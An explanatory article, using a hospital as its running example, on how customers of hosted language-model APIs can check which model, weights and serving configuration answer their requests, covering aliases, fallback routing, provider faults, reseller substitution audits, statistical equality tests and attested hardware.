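Suppose a hospital secretary asks a program to write a letter to a patient. The program passes the text to a client library, which turns it into a web request. The request goes through a gateway such as LiteLLM, and perhaps a reseller such as a cloud company, to the provider's endpoint. The provider can then add instructions that the hospital never sees and filter the text. A router sends the request to a group of servers, whose serving software runs the weights in some number format on some kind of chip. The reply may pass through more filters on its way back.

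The third column of this table lists statements that large providers make, though not every provider makes all of them.

| Layer | What the customer can verify | What the provider merely states | What stays undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client library | Version, hashes and usually the source code | Which package is official | Little |
| Gateway or reseller | Software and logs of its own gateway; only the server's identity for a reseller | That the reseller offers the same models | Whether a reseller changed or redirected the request |
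| Endpoint | That the server has a valid certificate for its domain | The region that handles the request | What happens to the text after decryption |
| Hidden instructions and filters | Refusals and error codes | Categories that the filters block; sometimes the instructions | Exact rules and thresholds |
| Routing | That the name in the reply matches the name requested | Which model answered after a refusal | Which servers got the request, and why |
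| Serving software | Speed and obvious faults | A label for the configuration; accounts of past faults | The code, and most updates to it |
| Numeric precision | Nothing directly | Occasional details | The format of the weights, for most closed models |
| Weights | Nothing directly | That a snapshot's weights never change | Their hash and, usually, their number |
| Training data | Nothing | A summary and a cut-off date | The full list of sources, and their hashes |
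| Hardware | Nothing without remote attestation | The kinds of chip in use | Which chip produced an answer |

### What an encrypted connection proves

The request travels over TLS, the encryption that also protects web browsing. When the connection opens, the server presents a certificate for its domain name and proves that it has the matching private key. After that, nobody along the route can read the text or change it unnoticed.

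This protection ends wherever a machine decrypts the text. If the hospital runs LiteLLM, one connection runs from the hospital's software to the gateway and another from the gateway to the provider, and the gateway can read everything that passes through it. If the hospital uses a reseller, the certificate belongs to the reseller, so the hospital has no cryptographic evidence that the model's maker ever received the request. Even a direct connection only shows which company's server replied, and that server can run any model.

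TLS doesn't leave lasting evidence of what the provider sent either. The hospital and the provider share the same session keys, so the hospital could have forged any reply in its own records. If it later complains about a harmful letter, it can't use the encryption to prove to a court that the provider sent it.

### Aliases, snapshots and retirement dates

Each request includes a model name, which can be a snapshot name or an alias. A snapshot name refers to one fixed version, while the provider can move an alias to a newer version, much like the `latest` tag on a container image. Anthropic has used confusingly similar names for snapshots and aliases of its Claude models. `claude-opus-4-5` is an alias for a dated snapshot, `claude-opus-4-5-20251101`, but `claude-opus-4-6`, which also has no date, is a snapshot, according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*. In October 2025 Anthropic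 said that it typically moved aliases within a week of a new release, and it advised customers to use fixed versions in production.

An alias can also refer to different models for different customers. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that the model behind an alias for its specialised cybersecurity models can change and depends on the access OpenAI has approved.

Pinning a snapshot fixes the weights if the company keeps its word. As with a version pin that has no hash, the hospital has nothing to compare, so it cannot check. Anthropic promises not to update the "weights or configuration" behind an existing name, but says that the request router, the safety filters and the sampling logic can change. Sampling logic is the code that picks each token from the model's probabilities, and many engineers would call that configuration. Anthropic tells customers that if a stable model starts behaving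 differently, the most likely cause is an infrastructure update.

OpenAI has offered a partial remedy, a field in the reply called `system_fingerprint`. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* says that a new value means OpenAI has changed something on its systems that may affect the output. Customers could combine it with a fixed random seed to get "(mostly) deterministic" answers. However, OpenAI assigns the fingerprint, so the hospital can't compute it, and the fingerprint doesn't describe what changed.

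A model's name may not identify a single configuration. The forum post *AI model fingerprints are not unique* reports that one user sent four requests to each of several older models and got two different fingerprints for the same name. A later post, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, says that OpenAI has marked the seed setting as deprecated in one interface and left it out of the newer one. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says that its API version of 21 October 2026 also rejects the three settings that customers used to control randomness.

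Snapshots also expire. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Requests to a retired model fail, so it can't be silently replaced by another. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they operate. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. But on 14 October 2026 it announced, without giving a reason in the notice, that it would shut down its remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots three months later, on 14 January 2027.

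Customers also lose evidence when a provider retires a model. If a patient complains about a letter two years after the hospital sent it, the hospital probably can't run the same snapshot again to see how it behaves. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models, but outsiders can't use them.

### When another model answers

A provider can also change the model in the middle of a conversation. Several recent Claude models have safety classifiers that block requests in areas such as biology and hacking. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that beneficial life-sciences work can trigger the biology classifier, so a letter about a dangerous infection might trigger it too.

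When a request is blocked on the API, the customer gets a refusal unless it has opted in to fallback, which sends the request to another model. The customer can name up to three models or let Anthropic choose. The reply includes the name of the model that answered and marks where one model took over from another. For about an hour afterwards, Anthropic may send later requests in that conversation straight to the second model. Those replies don't include the mark, so the hospital's program has to check the model name and the usage record every time. Anthropic doesn't publish its default routing for each model.

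When a filter in the Claude apps blocks a request to Claude Fable 5 or 5.1, Opus 5 may answer instead if the request concerns biology, and Opus 4.8 may answer if it concerns hacking techniques. This fallback is on by default and comes with a notice and a label. According to Anthropic, the filters also read files, search results and stored memories, so an attached document can change which model answers.

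OpenAI did something similar in Codex, its programming assistant. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes monitors that send high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking. According to a statement quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, notices to affected users were still to come, so some people probably got the older model without knowing. In its API, OpenAI instead returns an error or suspends access.

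These documented switches differ from fraud because a customer who reads the manual can expect them and usually detect them. But the customer detects them through labels that the provider writes, and a dishonest provider could put any model name in the reply.

### Changes that customers could not trace

Users have worried about unannounced changes since at least 2023, when many complained that GPT-4 was getting worse. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared its March and June versions and reported that its accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then pointed out that every number in the test was prime. When they tried composite numbers, the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime". The drop in accuracy reflected a change in the model's default answer, not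 a loss of ability.

Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers to the test and still reported a fall in accuracy, from 84% to 51%. They attributed it partly to the June version being less likely to follow requests to reason step by step. Even a change in how a model tends to respond can break a customer's software, so the study was a useful warning. The researchers could compare the two versions because OpenAI offered them under separate names. Customers cannot make that comparison when a provider changes the serving software behind a single name.

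Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that affected Claude Sonnet 4. On 5 August 2025, the router began sending 0.8% of requests for the model to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August made this worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests were misrouted. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted during the period. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than others.

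The second fault began on 25 August with a bad setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. Some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters.

The third came from rounding. The TPUs did some calculations with 16-bit numbers and others with 32-bit numbers, so two parts of the program could rank different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 it replaced the workaround with what it believed was a proper fix, which exposed a compiler bug that the workaround had been hiding. The bug sometimes made a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens return completely wrong results, even for a prompt that had worked the time before, but only with certain models and certain numbers of requests processed together.

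A customer had little chance of working this out. Anthropic's own tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The faults also differed by seller. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service, and the other two faults didn't affect partner clouds. In October 2025 Anthropic still described models with the same snapshot date as "identical across all platforms". The weights may well be identical, but the faults had made the answers differ between platforms.

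Anthropic's status page *Model output quality* (2025) shows that the company had identified the causes by 12 September 2025. It published the full account on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began. In that account, Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The level of detail makes this claim fairly believable, but customers cannot check it.

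A hosted model's hidden instructions can also change without the customer's knowledge. On 14 May 2025 someone at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, altered the prompt of the Grok bot that answers posts on X, instructing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The bot began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI called the change unauthorised in a statement reprinted by IT-Online. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the person responsible bypassed the company's review process, and Neowin notes that xAI didn't name them. The Decoder (2025) points out that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February.

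People noticed because Grok's posts were so strange. An instruction to favour one company's drugs in patient letters would be much harder to spot. xAI responded by publishing the bot's prompts on GitHub, which lets outsiders review the text but doesn't prove that the running bot uses it.

### Why a reference copy matters

Many companies sell access to open-weight models that they didn't make. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes why such a company might serve a different or cheaper model under the advertised name, a practice called model substitution. A model with 405 billion parameters costs much more to run than one with 70 billion, or than a quantised copy of itself. A company might also divert requests to another model when its servers are busy, without meaning to cheat anyone.

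For an open-weight model, the hospital can download the published weights, run them on rented machines and compare the answers with the service's. Statistical tests can make that comparison rigorous. Cai and colleagues test whether the service's answers to a prompt have the same probabilities as the advertised model's, which requires a trustworthy source of answers from the advertised model.

A closed model has no such source outside the provider's control. The hospital can compare today's answers with last month's, or Claude's answers on Anthropic's API with its answers on Amazon's cloud. The second comparison might have exposed the faults of August 2025. But matching answers wouldn't show that either service used the promised weights, because both get their weights from Anthropic.

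### Contracts, audits and outside evaluators

A hospital that can't check the model directly can ask the provider for promises or ask someone else to check. A contract can name the model snapshot, require notice before the provider changes filters or serving software, and give the hospital a right to audit. A false statement would then cost the provider money if it is discovered. Because the provider holds nearly all the evidence, the hospital should at least save the request number, time, model name and any fingerprint for each reply.

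Large providers also show customers security audits such as SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm examines whether a company has suitable controls and, in the more thorough type, whether it followed them over several months. A good auditor might have found that xAI's staff could bypass the review of prompts. But these audits examine procedures and don't normally establish which weights answered a particular request. The provider chooses and pays the auditor, so the hospital has to trust the audit firm's reputation as well as the provider.

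System cards, the reports in which developers describe a new model's abilities and safety tests, cover only the model the developer tested. A typical card gives customers no way to confirm that the same weights and filters are in use six months later.

Besides the public summary of training data, the EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to give technical information to firms that build on them, including the architecture and number of parameters. The European Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, which would provide stronger evidence than documents. But the Commission won't check the hospital's letters, and the hospital would learn only what the Commission decided to publish.

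In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Amodei made the commitment in an essay about pacing the development of the most advanced models, so the evaluators would have most reason to study new models and how the companies control them. They could also help ordinary customers if they hashed the weights they had evaluated and kept checking that the weights on the production servers had the same hash. Customers would then have to trust that the evaluators were independent, saw all the servers, and were free to publish unfavorable findings.

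Researchers have also designed an audit that doesn't require anyone to inspect the servers during use. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, use the short summary of its reasoning that a hosted model often shows next to its answer:

1. Before deployment, a trusted auditor gets access to each model and assigns it a secret set of tokens.
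2. The auditor trains a small add-on for each model that makes its summaries use those tokens slightly more often.
3. During use, the auditor counts the tokens in a published summary and checks whether the count fits the claimed model.

The method reliably detected swaps between model families and sizes in the researchers' tests. But it requires the provider's cooperation and checks only the summary. A provider that generates the summary and the letter separately could use the promised model for the summary and a cheaper one for the letter. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that proof about the answer needs either a tighter link between the answer and its summary or attestation from the servers.

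### What providers could disclose without giving away the model

Providers have good reasons for secrecy. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without paying for its training and without its filters. Exact filter rules would help people evade them, and details of the serving software would help intruders and competitors. According to Cai and colleagues, several major providers removed or restricted an ordinary API setting after researchers showed that they could use it to reconstruct a model's scores for every possible next token.

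These reasons justify hiding the weights and the filter rules, but not everything else. A provider could publish a hash of each snapshot's weights in a transparency log. Nobody can recover the weights from the hash, and adding a secret random value before hashing would stop a competitor from testing whether the model is an unmodified copy of an open one. The hospital itself couldn't check the hash, but an auditor could, and the provider couldn't quietly change its account later.

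Providers could also number every version of the router, filters, hidden instructions and serving software, and publish the date of each change. Customers who saw worse answers on 29 August 2025 could then have connected them with that day's change to the load balancer, a connection that Anthropic says it didn't immediately make. Version numbers wouldn't reveal how the software works. Publishing the number format of the weights would reveal more, because competitors could use it to estimate costs. Still, Anthropic disclosed its chip types and some of its number formats when it explained the faults, so it evidently didn't consider those details too dangerous to share.

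The most useful addition for the hospital would be a signed receipt with each reply, containing hashes of the request, the answer and the snapshot, along with the version numbers and the time. A dishonest provider could sign a false receipt, but unlike TLS, the receipt would give the hospital a statement that it could show to an auditor or a court and that the provider couldn't plausibly deny having made.

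## Testing from outside which model an API serves

A hospital without signed receipts or an auditor's report can still test an API by comparing its answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. Suppose the hospital's own servers become too busy for the summarising model, so it pays a company to run the same open-weight model. The hospital can keep the published weights running on one machine as the reference copy, send the same prompts to the copy and the company's API, and compare the answers. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the company isn't serving the model the way the hospital runs it.

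### Why an honest provider's answers vary

Two identical copies of a model often answer the same prompt differently. The serving software normally picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Customers can often set the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable token. Even then, answers can differ because rounding depends on the type of GPU and on the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word.

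In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters at temperature zero on three types of NVIDIA GPU. For 31 to 100% of problems, depending on the model and the benchmark, at least two of the GPUs produced different text. Changes in batching alone altered up to 25% of the answers between runs on one type of GPU. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) examines token probabilities instead of the generated text. Batching noticeably shifted probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 but had much less effect on those close to 0 or 1. The shifts were similar in size for four models and on both NVIDIA and Huawei chips.

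Providers could remove most of this variation. In 2025 Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant GPU programs, which add numbers in the same order however many requests share the batch. According to Cooper and colleagues, this made matrix multiplication about 20% slower, and different types of GPU could still produce different results. Cooper and colleagues' software, ReproFuse, also fixes the order across GPU types for the matrix multiplications that make up most of the computation. In eleven of twelve tests, every answer was identical on all three GPUs. In the twelfth, the answers to one problem differed because of a step that ReproFuse doesn't cover. If the company and the hospital both used such software at temperature zero, a single different token would be suspicious. Without such software, the hospital has to compare answers statistically.

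### What each method needs

| Method | What the tester needs | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model its name | One answer | Almost nothing |
| Text classifier | Many answers from every candidate model | A different model family |
| Benchmark | Questions with known answers | A much weaker model |
| Two-sample test | Answers from the API and from a trusted source | A different model, and most heavily quantised copies |
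| Log-probability comparison | Token probabilities from the API, and the reference weights | Small changes to the weights |
| Token check with a shared seed | The seed, the provider's sampling method and the reference weights | Small changes, sometimes from a single answer |

Asking the model its name doesn't verify which model is running, because the reply is generated text. The model may have learned another model's name from its training data, and the provider can put any name in the hidden instructions. Even a correct name wouldn't show whether the weights are quantised.

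A text classifier learns patterns in each model's writing. In tests by Cai and colleagues, classifiers could separate model families but did no better than chance, about 50%, at distinguishing a model from its quantised copy.

Benchmarks can fail to reveal that an API is serving a completely different model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, compared GPT-4o-mini with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that a reseller seemed to be selling as GPT-4o-mini. On a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 44.6% and Qwen 42.9%. Their scores differed clearly only on a mathematics competition, at 14.4% and 3.3%. A genuine model's scores also vary. Cooper and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which one model's accuracy on a similar competition changed by up to 9% depending on the GPUs and batch size.

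### The two-sample test

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) proposed a test in *Model Equality Testing* that needs only text. The tester collects several answers to each prompt from both sources. For any two answers to the same prompt, let *k* be the number of positions at which they have the same token. The distance between the sources is

*D* = (average *k* within the reference answers) + (average *k* within the API's answers) − 2 × (average *k* between the two groups)

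If both sources run the same model, answers match across the groups about as often as within them, and *D* is close to zero.

Suppose the reference copy describes a patient as "stable and improving" and then as "stable and well", while the API returns "improving and stable" and "improving and well". The two reference answers match in two word positions, and so do the two API answers. The four pairs of one reference answer and one API answer match in one, one, one and two positions, an average of 1.25. *D* is therefore 2 + 2 − (2 × 1.25), or 1.5.

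Four answers are too few to show whether the sources differ. To see how large *D* can get by chance, the tester shuffles the answers to each prompt between the two groups, recalculates *D*, and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a *D* at least as large as the original, the tester concludes that the sources differ.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia in five languages for up to 50 tokens. The alterations they tested included 8-bit and 4-bit copies and hidden watermarks. With 250 answers, an average of ten per prompt, the test detected the typical alteration 77.4% of the time. It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, but most users would accept either as faithful.

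Many APIs return text without showing how the model divided it into tokens, so the tester must compare characters instead, which makes the test weaker. Comparing characters still detected every swap between 13 models, except for swaps between some pairs in Meta's Llama family, which it detected about three times in four.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies, all serving one of four Llama models. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the 16-bit and the 32-bit weights. Eleven of the 31 failed, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed for all four models. Its answers for the smallest model differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as the answers of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did.

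A failed test doesn't show why the answers differ. Perplexity's answers seemed less varied than the reference copy's, which could come from a different temperature setting as easily as from a cheaper model. Nor does passing prove that the weights are untouched. Together.ai passed every test, though it disclosed that it quantised its models. The researchers disclose that Liang co-founded Together.ai, and say they didn't share the work with any of the providers before publication.

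### Log-probabilities and shared seeds

Some APIs return the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens. The tester can feed the API's answer to the reference copy and compare the two sets of log-probabilities at each position. This takes far fewer requests than comparing text, because each position gives a measurement as well as a choice of word. Cai and colleagues consider log-probabilities stronger evidence when they are available, but a provider can stop returning them.

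The comparison has to allow for rounding differences that occur even when the API serves the right model. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, moving a 16-bit model to another type of GPU typically changed the ratio between the probabilities of the top two tokens by about 6%. Fu and colleagues' results suggest that the tolerance should be narrower for probabilities close to 0 or 1, where batching has less effect.

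A shared random seed lets the tester check sampled tokens too. The serving software picks each token by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose "stable" has a probability of 0.50 and covers the numbers from 0 to 0.50, while "improving" covers the next range. If the number is 0.47, the software picks "stable". Rounding differences in the genuine model might move the boundary to 0.49, which would not change the choice. A quantised copy might move it to 0.45, and the software would then pick "improving". A tester with the same seed knows the number was 0.47 and can see that the genuine model would have picked "stable".

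The tester gives the reference copy the API's own text up to each position, so one mismatch doesn't affect the tokens after it. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary rounding changes one token in 200 and quantisation changes one in 20. A 400-token letter would then contain about 2 mismatches if the provider is honest and about 20 if it serves a quantised copy. This method works only if the provider uses the tester's seed and discloses exactly how it samples. OpenAI's retreat from the seed setting was a step in the wrong direction.

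### When only some requests go elsewhere

A provider could send only some requests to a cheaper model. Let *q* be the share it diverts. *D* estimates the squared distance between two averages, one that describes the reference model's answers and one that describes the API's. Call the averages for the real and the cheaper model *μ* and *ν*. The API's average is then (1 − *q*)*μ* + *qν*, which differs from *μ* by *q*(*ν* − *μ*). The squared distance is

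*q*² × ‖*ν* − *μ*‖²

Diverting a tenth of the requests therefore makes *D* a hundred times smaller. Chance variation in *D* is inversely proportional to the number of answers, so the tester needs about 1/*q*² times as many answers. The table starts from the 250 answers in the simulations. It uses the price of the most expensive endpoint that Gao and colleagues tested in 2024, where 250 short answers cost $0.14.

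| Share diverted | Answers needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 250 | $0.14 |
| 50% | 1,000 | $0.56 |
| 10% | 25,000 | $14 |
| 1% | 2.5 million | $1,400 |

In August 2025, a routing fault at Anthropic initially misdirected 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4. If the wrong servers' answers had differed from the right ones about as much as a quantised copy's answers differ from the original model's, a customer would have needed nearly 4 million answers to detect the fault. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misdirected, about 10,000 answers would have been enough, but the customer would have had to collect them within that hour.

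Methods that can judge a single answer do much better, because the tester needs to sample only one diverted request. If 10% of requests are diverted, 22 random requests give a 90% chance of including at least one, as with replayed training segments. A token check with a shared seed might be accurate enough to judge single answers, at least long ones.

### Hiding the test in ordinary traffic

A dishonest provider could easily recognise the test prompts used by Gao and colleagues, which are fragments of Wikipedia, each sent about ten times with the same short limit on the answer. The provider could then send those prompts to the real model and all others to a cheaper one, and it would pass the test however many answers the tester collected.

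Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) designed *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* to avoid this. Their test sends each prompt to the API only once, and the prompts can be ordinary requests. The tester then does the following:

1. Generate many answers to the same prompt on the reference copy.
2. Score every answer, including the API's, by how highly the reference model ranks each of its tokens.
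3. Find where the API's answer falls among the others. If 63 of 100 reference answers have lower scores and none is tied with it, its position is 0.63.
4. Repeat this for many prompts and check whether the positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the API runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall in any position, so the positions spread out evenly. If it runs a different model, they tend to bunch up. In Zhu and colleagues' own experiments, this test detected more substitutions than Gao and colleagues' test with the same number of API calls. The experiments covered quantised copies, fine-tuned copies, hidden instructions and completely different models. The 1/*q*² rule still applies, because diverting fewer requests reduces the unevenness in the same way.

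Instead of sending test prompts, the hospital could save its normal requests and the API's answers, pick some at random a week later, and run those requests on the reference copy. The provider can't treat these requests differently, because the hospital hadn't picked them yet when they arrived. Real requests contain patient data, so the reference copy would have to run on the hospital's own machines. It would also need the same instructions and sampling settings as the API.

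If tests are unpredictable, a provider can't behave well only while it is being tested. Unpredictability doesn't help when *q* is small, however. A published audit of someone else's account also doesn't show how the provider treats the hospital's account.

### What audits of resellers and vendors found

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, most of them at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, studied "shadow APIs", services that use their own accounts to sell access to models such as GPT-5 in places where the maker doesn't offer it, without disclosing where requests go. The researchers found 17 of these services, used in 187 academic papers. Between September and December 2025, they tested eight models at three popular services, or 24 endpoints, and compared them with the makers' official APIs.

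Their main tool was LLMmap, which sends questions chosen to bring out differences between models and finds the closest match to the answers in a database. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a model other than the one advertised. The researchers also ran Gao and colleagues' test on up to four sets of prompts per endpoint. It found a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons, when about three would be expected by chance.

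To measure the error rates, they set up six endpoints of their own, three honest and three not.

| Test | Honest endpoints wrongly flagged | Substitutions missed |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| Gao and colleagues' test | 4.7% | 18.7% |

LLMmap is probably less reliable on real services than these figures suggest. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, yet their scores in the mathematics competition were only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5's. A model that small could hardly score so high, so LLMmap may have misidentified the model, or the services may have diverted only some requests. Four of the eleven mismatches were with a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which a service trying to save money would be unlikely to substitute. The evidence of substitution is stronger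 for DeepSeek-Reasoner. At two of the services it matched a version that doesn't reason before answering, and at one of these its competition score fell by 39 points.

The most worrying result for a hospital is Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on questions from a medical licensing exam, which fell from 83.8% on Google's own API to about 37% at each of the three services. LLMmap still identified the model correctly at all three, and Gao and colleagues' test found no difference on the competition problems. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the services had turned off or cut back the model's reasoning. The three drops were so similar that a common cause seems likely, perhaps a shared supplier or a setting that the services' software failed to pass on. Whatever the cause, the hospital should test with the kind of work it does. Paying more wouldn't have helped, because price didn't predict how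 much accuracy an endpoint lost.

In 2025 Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight Kimi models, began publishing comparisons between its own API and other vendors' versions of Kimi K2. The comparisons measure how often a vendor's version calls an outside tool when Moonshot's does, and whether the calls are correctly formatted. This helps customers, since a badly formatted call can break their software, but it can't distinguish a cheaper copy of the model from a bug in the serving software. Moonshot also competes with the vendors it tests.

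The audit based on reasoning summaries, described in the previous section, gets a stronger signal because the provider cooperates. The auditor scores a summary by taking its count of secret tokens, subtracting the average for genuine summaries of the same length, and dividing by their standard deviation. In another invented example, genuine summaries contain 60 such tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 6, so a summary with 42 scores −3 and would probably fail. Zhang, Sun and colleagues define a model's identity by its family and size, so they count a quantised copy as the same model and treat detecting quantisation as a separate, secondary task. They also report that the method has limits when summaries are heavily rewritten or someone tries to forge the signal.

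### Closed models: detecting change

The hospital can test the closed model that drafts its letters by using the API's earlier answers as the baseline. Gao and colleagues suggest this use of their test, which needs only text. Zhu and colleagues' test and the token checks can't be used here because they need the model's weights.

With this baseline, the hospital can detect a change but can't tell which model it has. If the provider was already serving a cheaper model on the first day, the baseline came from that model, and later answers will match it. An alarm doesn't show that the weights changed, because the provider may have changed something else, such as a filter. If the hospital buys through a reseller, it can also use the model maker's own API as the reference, as Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did.

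The test doesn't require control over the temperature, as long as both sets of answers use the same settings, so it can work with APIs that no longer accept a temperature setting. When the provider retires the snapshot, the hospital has to collect a new baseline.

### A monitoring procedure

A hospital could monitor either kind of API like this:

1. Collect a baseline. For an open-weight model, generate it on the reference copy in every number format the hospital would accept, and raise an alarm only if the API differs from all of them. For a closed model, collect it from the API at different times of day, soon after staff have checked that the letters are good. Then split the baseline in half and compare the halves. If they differ, something is wrong with the setup.
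2. Write several hundred prompts that resemble real work but describe invented patients, and use a random 25 each day. Fix any dates in them. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, which alone changed the answers to as many as 37.6% of problems when a test ran past midnight.
3. Collect ten answers per prompt, or 250 a day. That should reveal a complete switch to another model within a few days. Keep the answers and test them together every few months as well, because 100 days' worth is enough to detect a 10% diversion. The baseline for that test has to be about as large, which is easy with a reference copy but doubles the bill for a closed model.
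4. Set the threshold with the number of tests in mind. A daily test at the 5% level would raise about 18 false alarms a year. At 1% there would be three or four, and if the hospital repeats the test with different prompts before acting, two false results in a row should happen about once in 27 years. A stricter threshold also misses more real changes, so the hospital shouldn't set it lower than it needs to.
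5. When the second test also fails, look for a cause on the hospital's side first, such as an update to the client library or the gateway. Check the model name in the replies and the provider's notices, and run the same prompts through another seller if there is one. Then have staff read a sample of recent letters, because a large *D* doesn't always mean worse answers. In Gao and colleagues' audit, it was only moderately related to differences in coding accuracy.

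Zhang, Jiang and colleagues advise researchers to avoid an endpoint as soon as it fails any check. That makes sense for an anonymous reseller, but it is too hasty for a provider under contract, given how often these tests flag endpoints that serve the advertised model. The hospital can send such a provider the dates, request numbers and answers and ask for an explanation. If the letters have become worse, the hospital can use its downloaded model to write them in the meantime.

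## Proof supplied by the provider: attested hardware and cryptographic proofs

Tests from outside can't show which weights a closed model uses, and they easily miss a provider that diverts a small share of requests. A provider can offer customers better evidence by running the model on processors that sign a statement about their own software, or by sending a mathematical proof with each answer.

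### Checking an attested server

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a processor, designed so that even someone who controls the machine's operating system can't read or change what is inside. Current server processors can protect a whole virtual machine this way. Suppose the company that runs the summarising model when the hospital's own servers are busy uses such machines. Remote attestation lets the hospital's program check what they run before it sends any patient data. Tinfoil, which sells access to open-weight models on attested servers, documents a procedure much like this one:

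1. As the machine boots, the processor hashes the firmware, the core of the operating system and the start-up settings. Without this measurement, the company could add a line to the server program that sends some requests to a cheaper model.
2. The measured software checks the weights as it loads them. If it didn't, the approved program would serve whatever weights the company put on the disk.
3. The software also checks that each GPU is in its protected mode, and refuses to start otherwise. An unprotected GPU would let the company change the weights in GPU memory.
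4. The processor signs the measurement, and the client follows a chain of certificates from the signing key back to the chip's maker. Without the chain, the company could write the report itself.
5. The client makes sure the report is current, typically by sending a random number that the processor has to include in what it signs. Otherwise the company could replay a report from before it changed the software.
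6. The client compares the measurement with a published value. A client that skips this step would accept a genuine report about malicious software.
7. The client checks that the report contains the public key of the server at the other end of its encrypted connection. If it doesn't, the company could show a report from an honest machine and answer from a different one.

Tinfoil handles the fifth step differently. Its machines get their report once, at boot, and the server must prove on each new connection that it still has the private key that belongs to the report, so a copied report is useless without the key. The company could still keep an old release with a known flaw in service, so Tinfoil is adding a check, now in beta, that requires a statement about the release issued within the past seven days. The check works like the expiring indexes that software archives use.

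The second step needs special treatment because the server loads the weights from disk after the processor has finished measuring. In *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running*, Tinfoil (2026) describes building a hash tree over the disk image that contains the weights and putting the root in the start-up settings, which the processor does measure. The root is 32 bytes for 140 GB of weights. A Linux component called dm-verity then checks every 4 KB block as the server program reads it and returns an error if the block doesn't match. Because the check happens during reading, it catches changes made to a file after a signature check. The hospital can download the same version of the model from Hugging Face, build the disk image and see whether it gets the same root.

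### Why someone has to read the server's code

A measurement is only a hash of a program, so it doesn't establish that the program is honest. A server could hash the promised weights, report the correct root and then load different weights. Attestation therefore shows very little until someone has examined the measured program.

Tinfoil publishes its source code, builds the image reproducibly and records the expected measurement in Sigstore's transparency log. The log shows which file the build service produced, and an auditor can rebuild the image to confirm that it matches the source. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which covers the servers behind some of the AI features on its devices, describes a weaker guarantee. Apple publishes every production image but only part of the source code, so researchers mostly have to work from machine code. Apple may also take up to 90 days after logging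 an image to publish it. During that time, a phone may send data to software that no outsider has examined, although Apple can't later remove the log entry unnoticed.

The hospital also needs to know which server it has checked. Its program verifies Tinfoil's router, and the router verifies the machine that runs the model. Tinfoil says it compiles the list of models and their code repositories into the router's program, so it can't point a model at another repository without releasing a new router. But the router accepts the latest release from each repository, so Tinfoil could change a model's weights by publishing a new release. The change would be public, but the hospital would have to look for it, for example by recording the release the router lists for each model.

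### Attesting weights that nobody may see

The maker of the closed model that drafts the hospital's letters could use the same procedure without publishing its weights. In a design by Cai and colleagues, the server program is open and the weights are secret. The program hashes the weights and ensures that a given model name always has the same hash. If the report includes the hash, the hospital can compare it with last month's hash and with the one another customer received. If the provider quietly switched to a quantised copy, the hash in the report would change.

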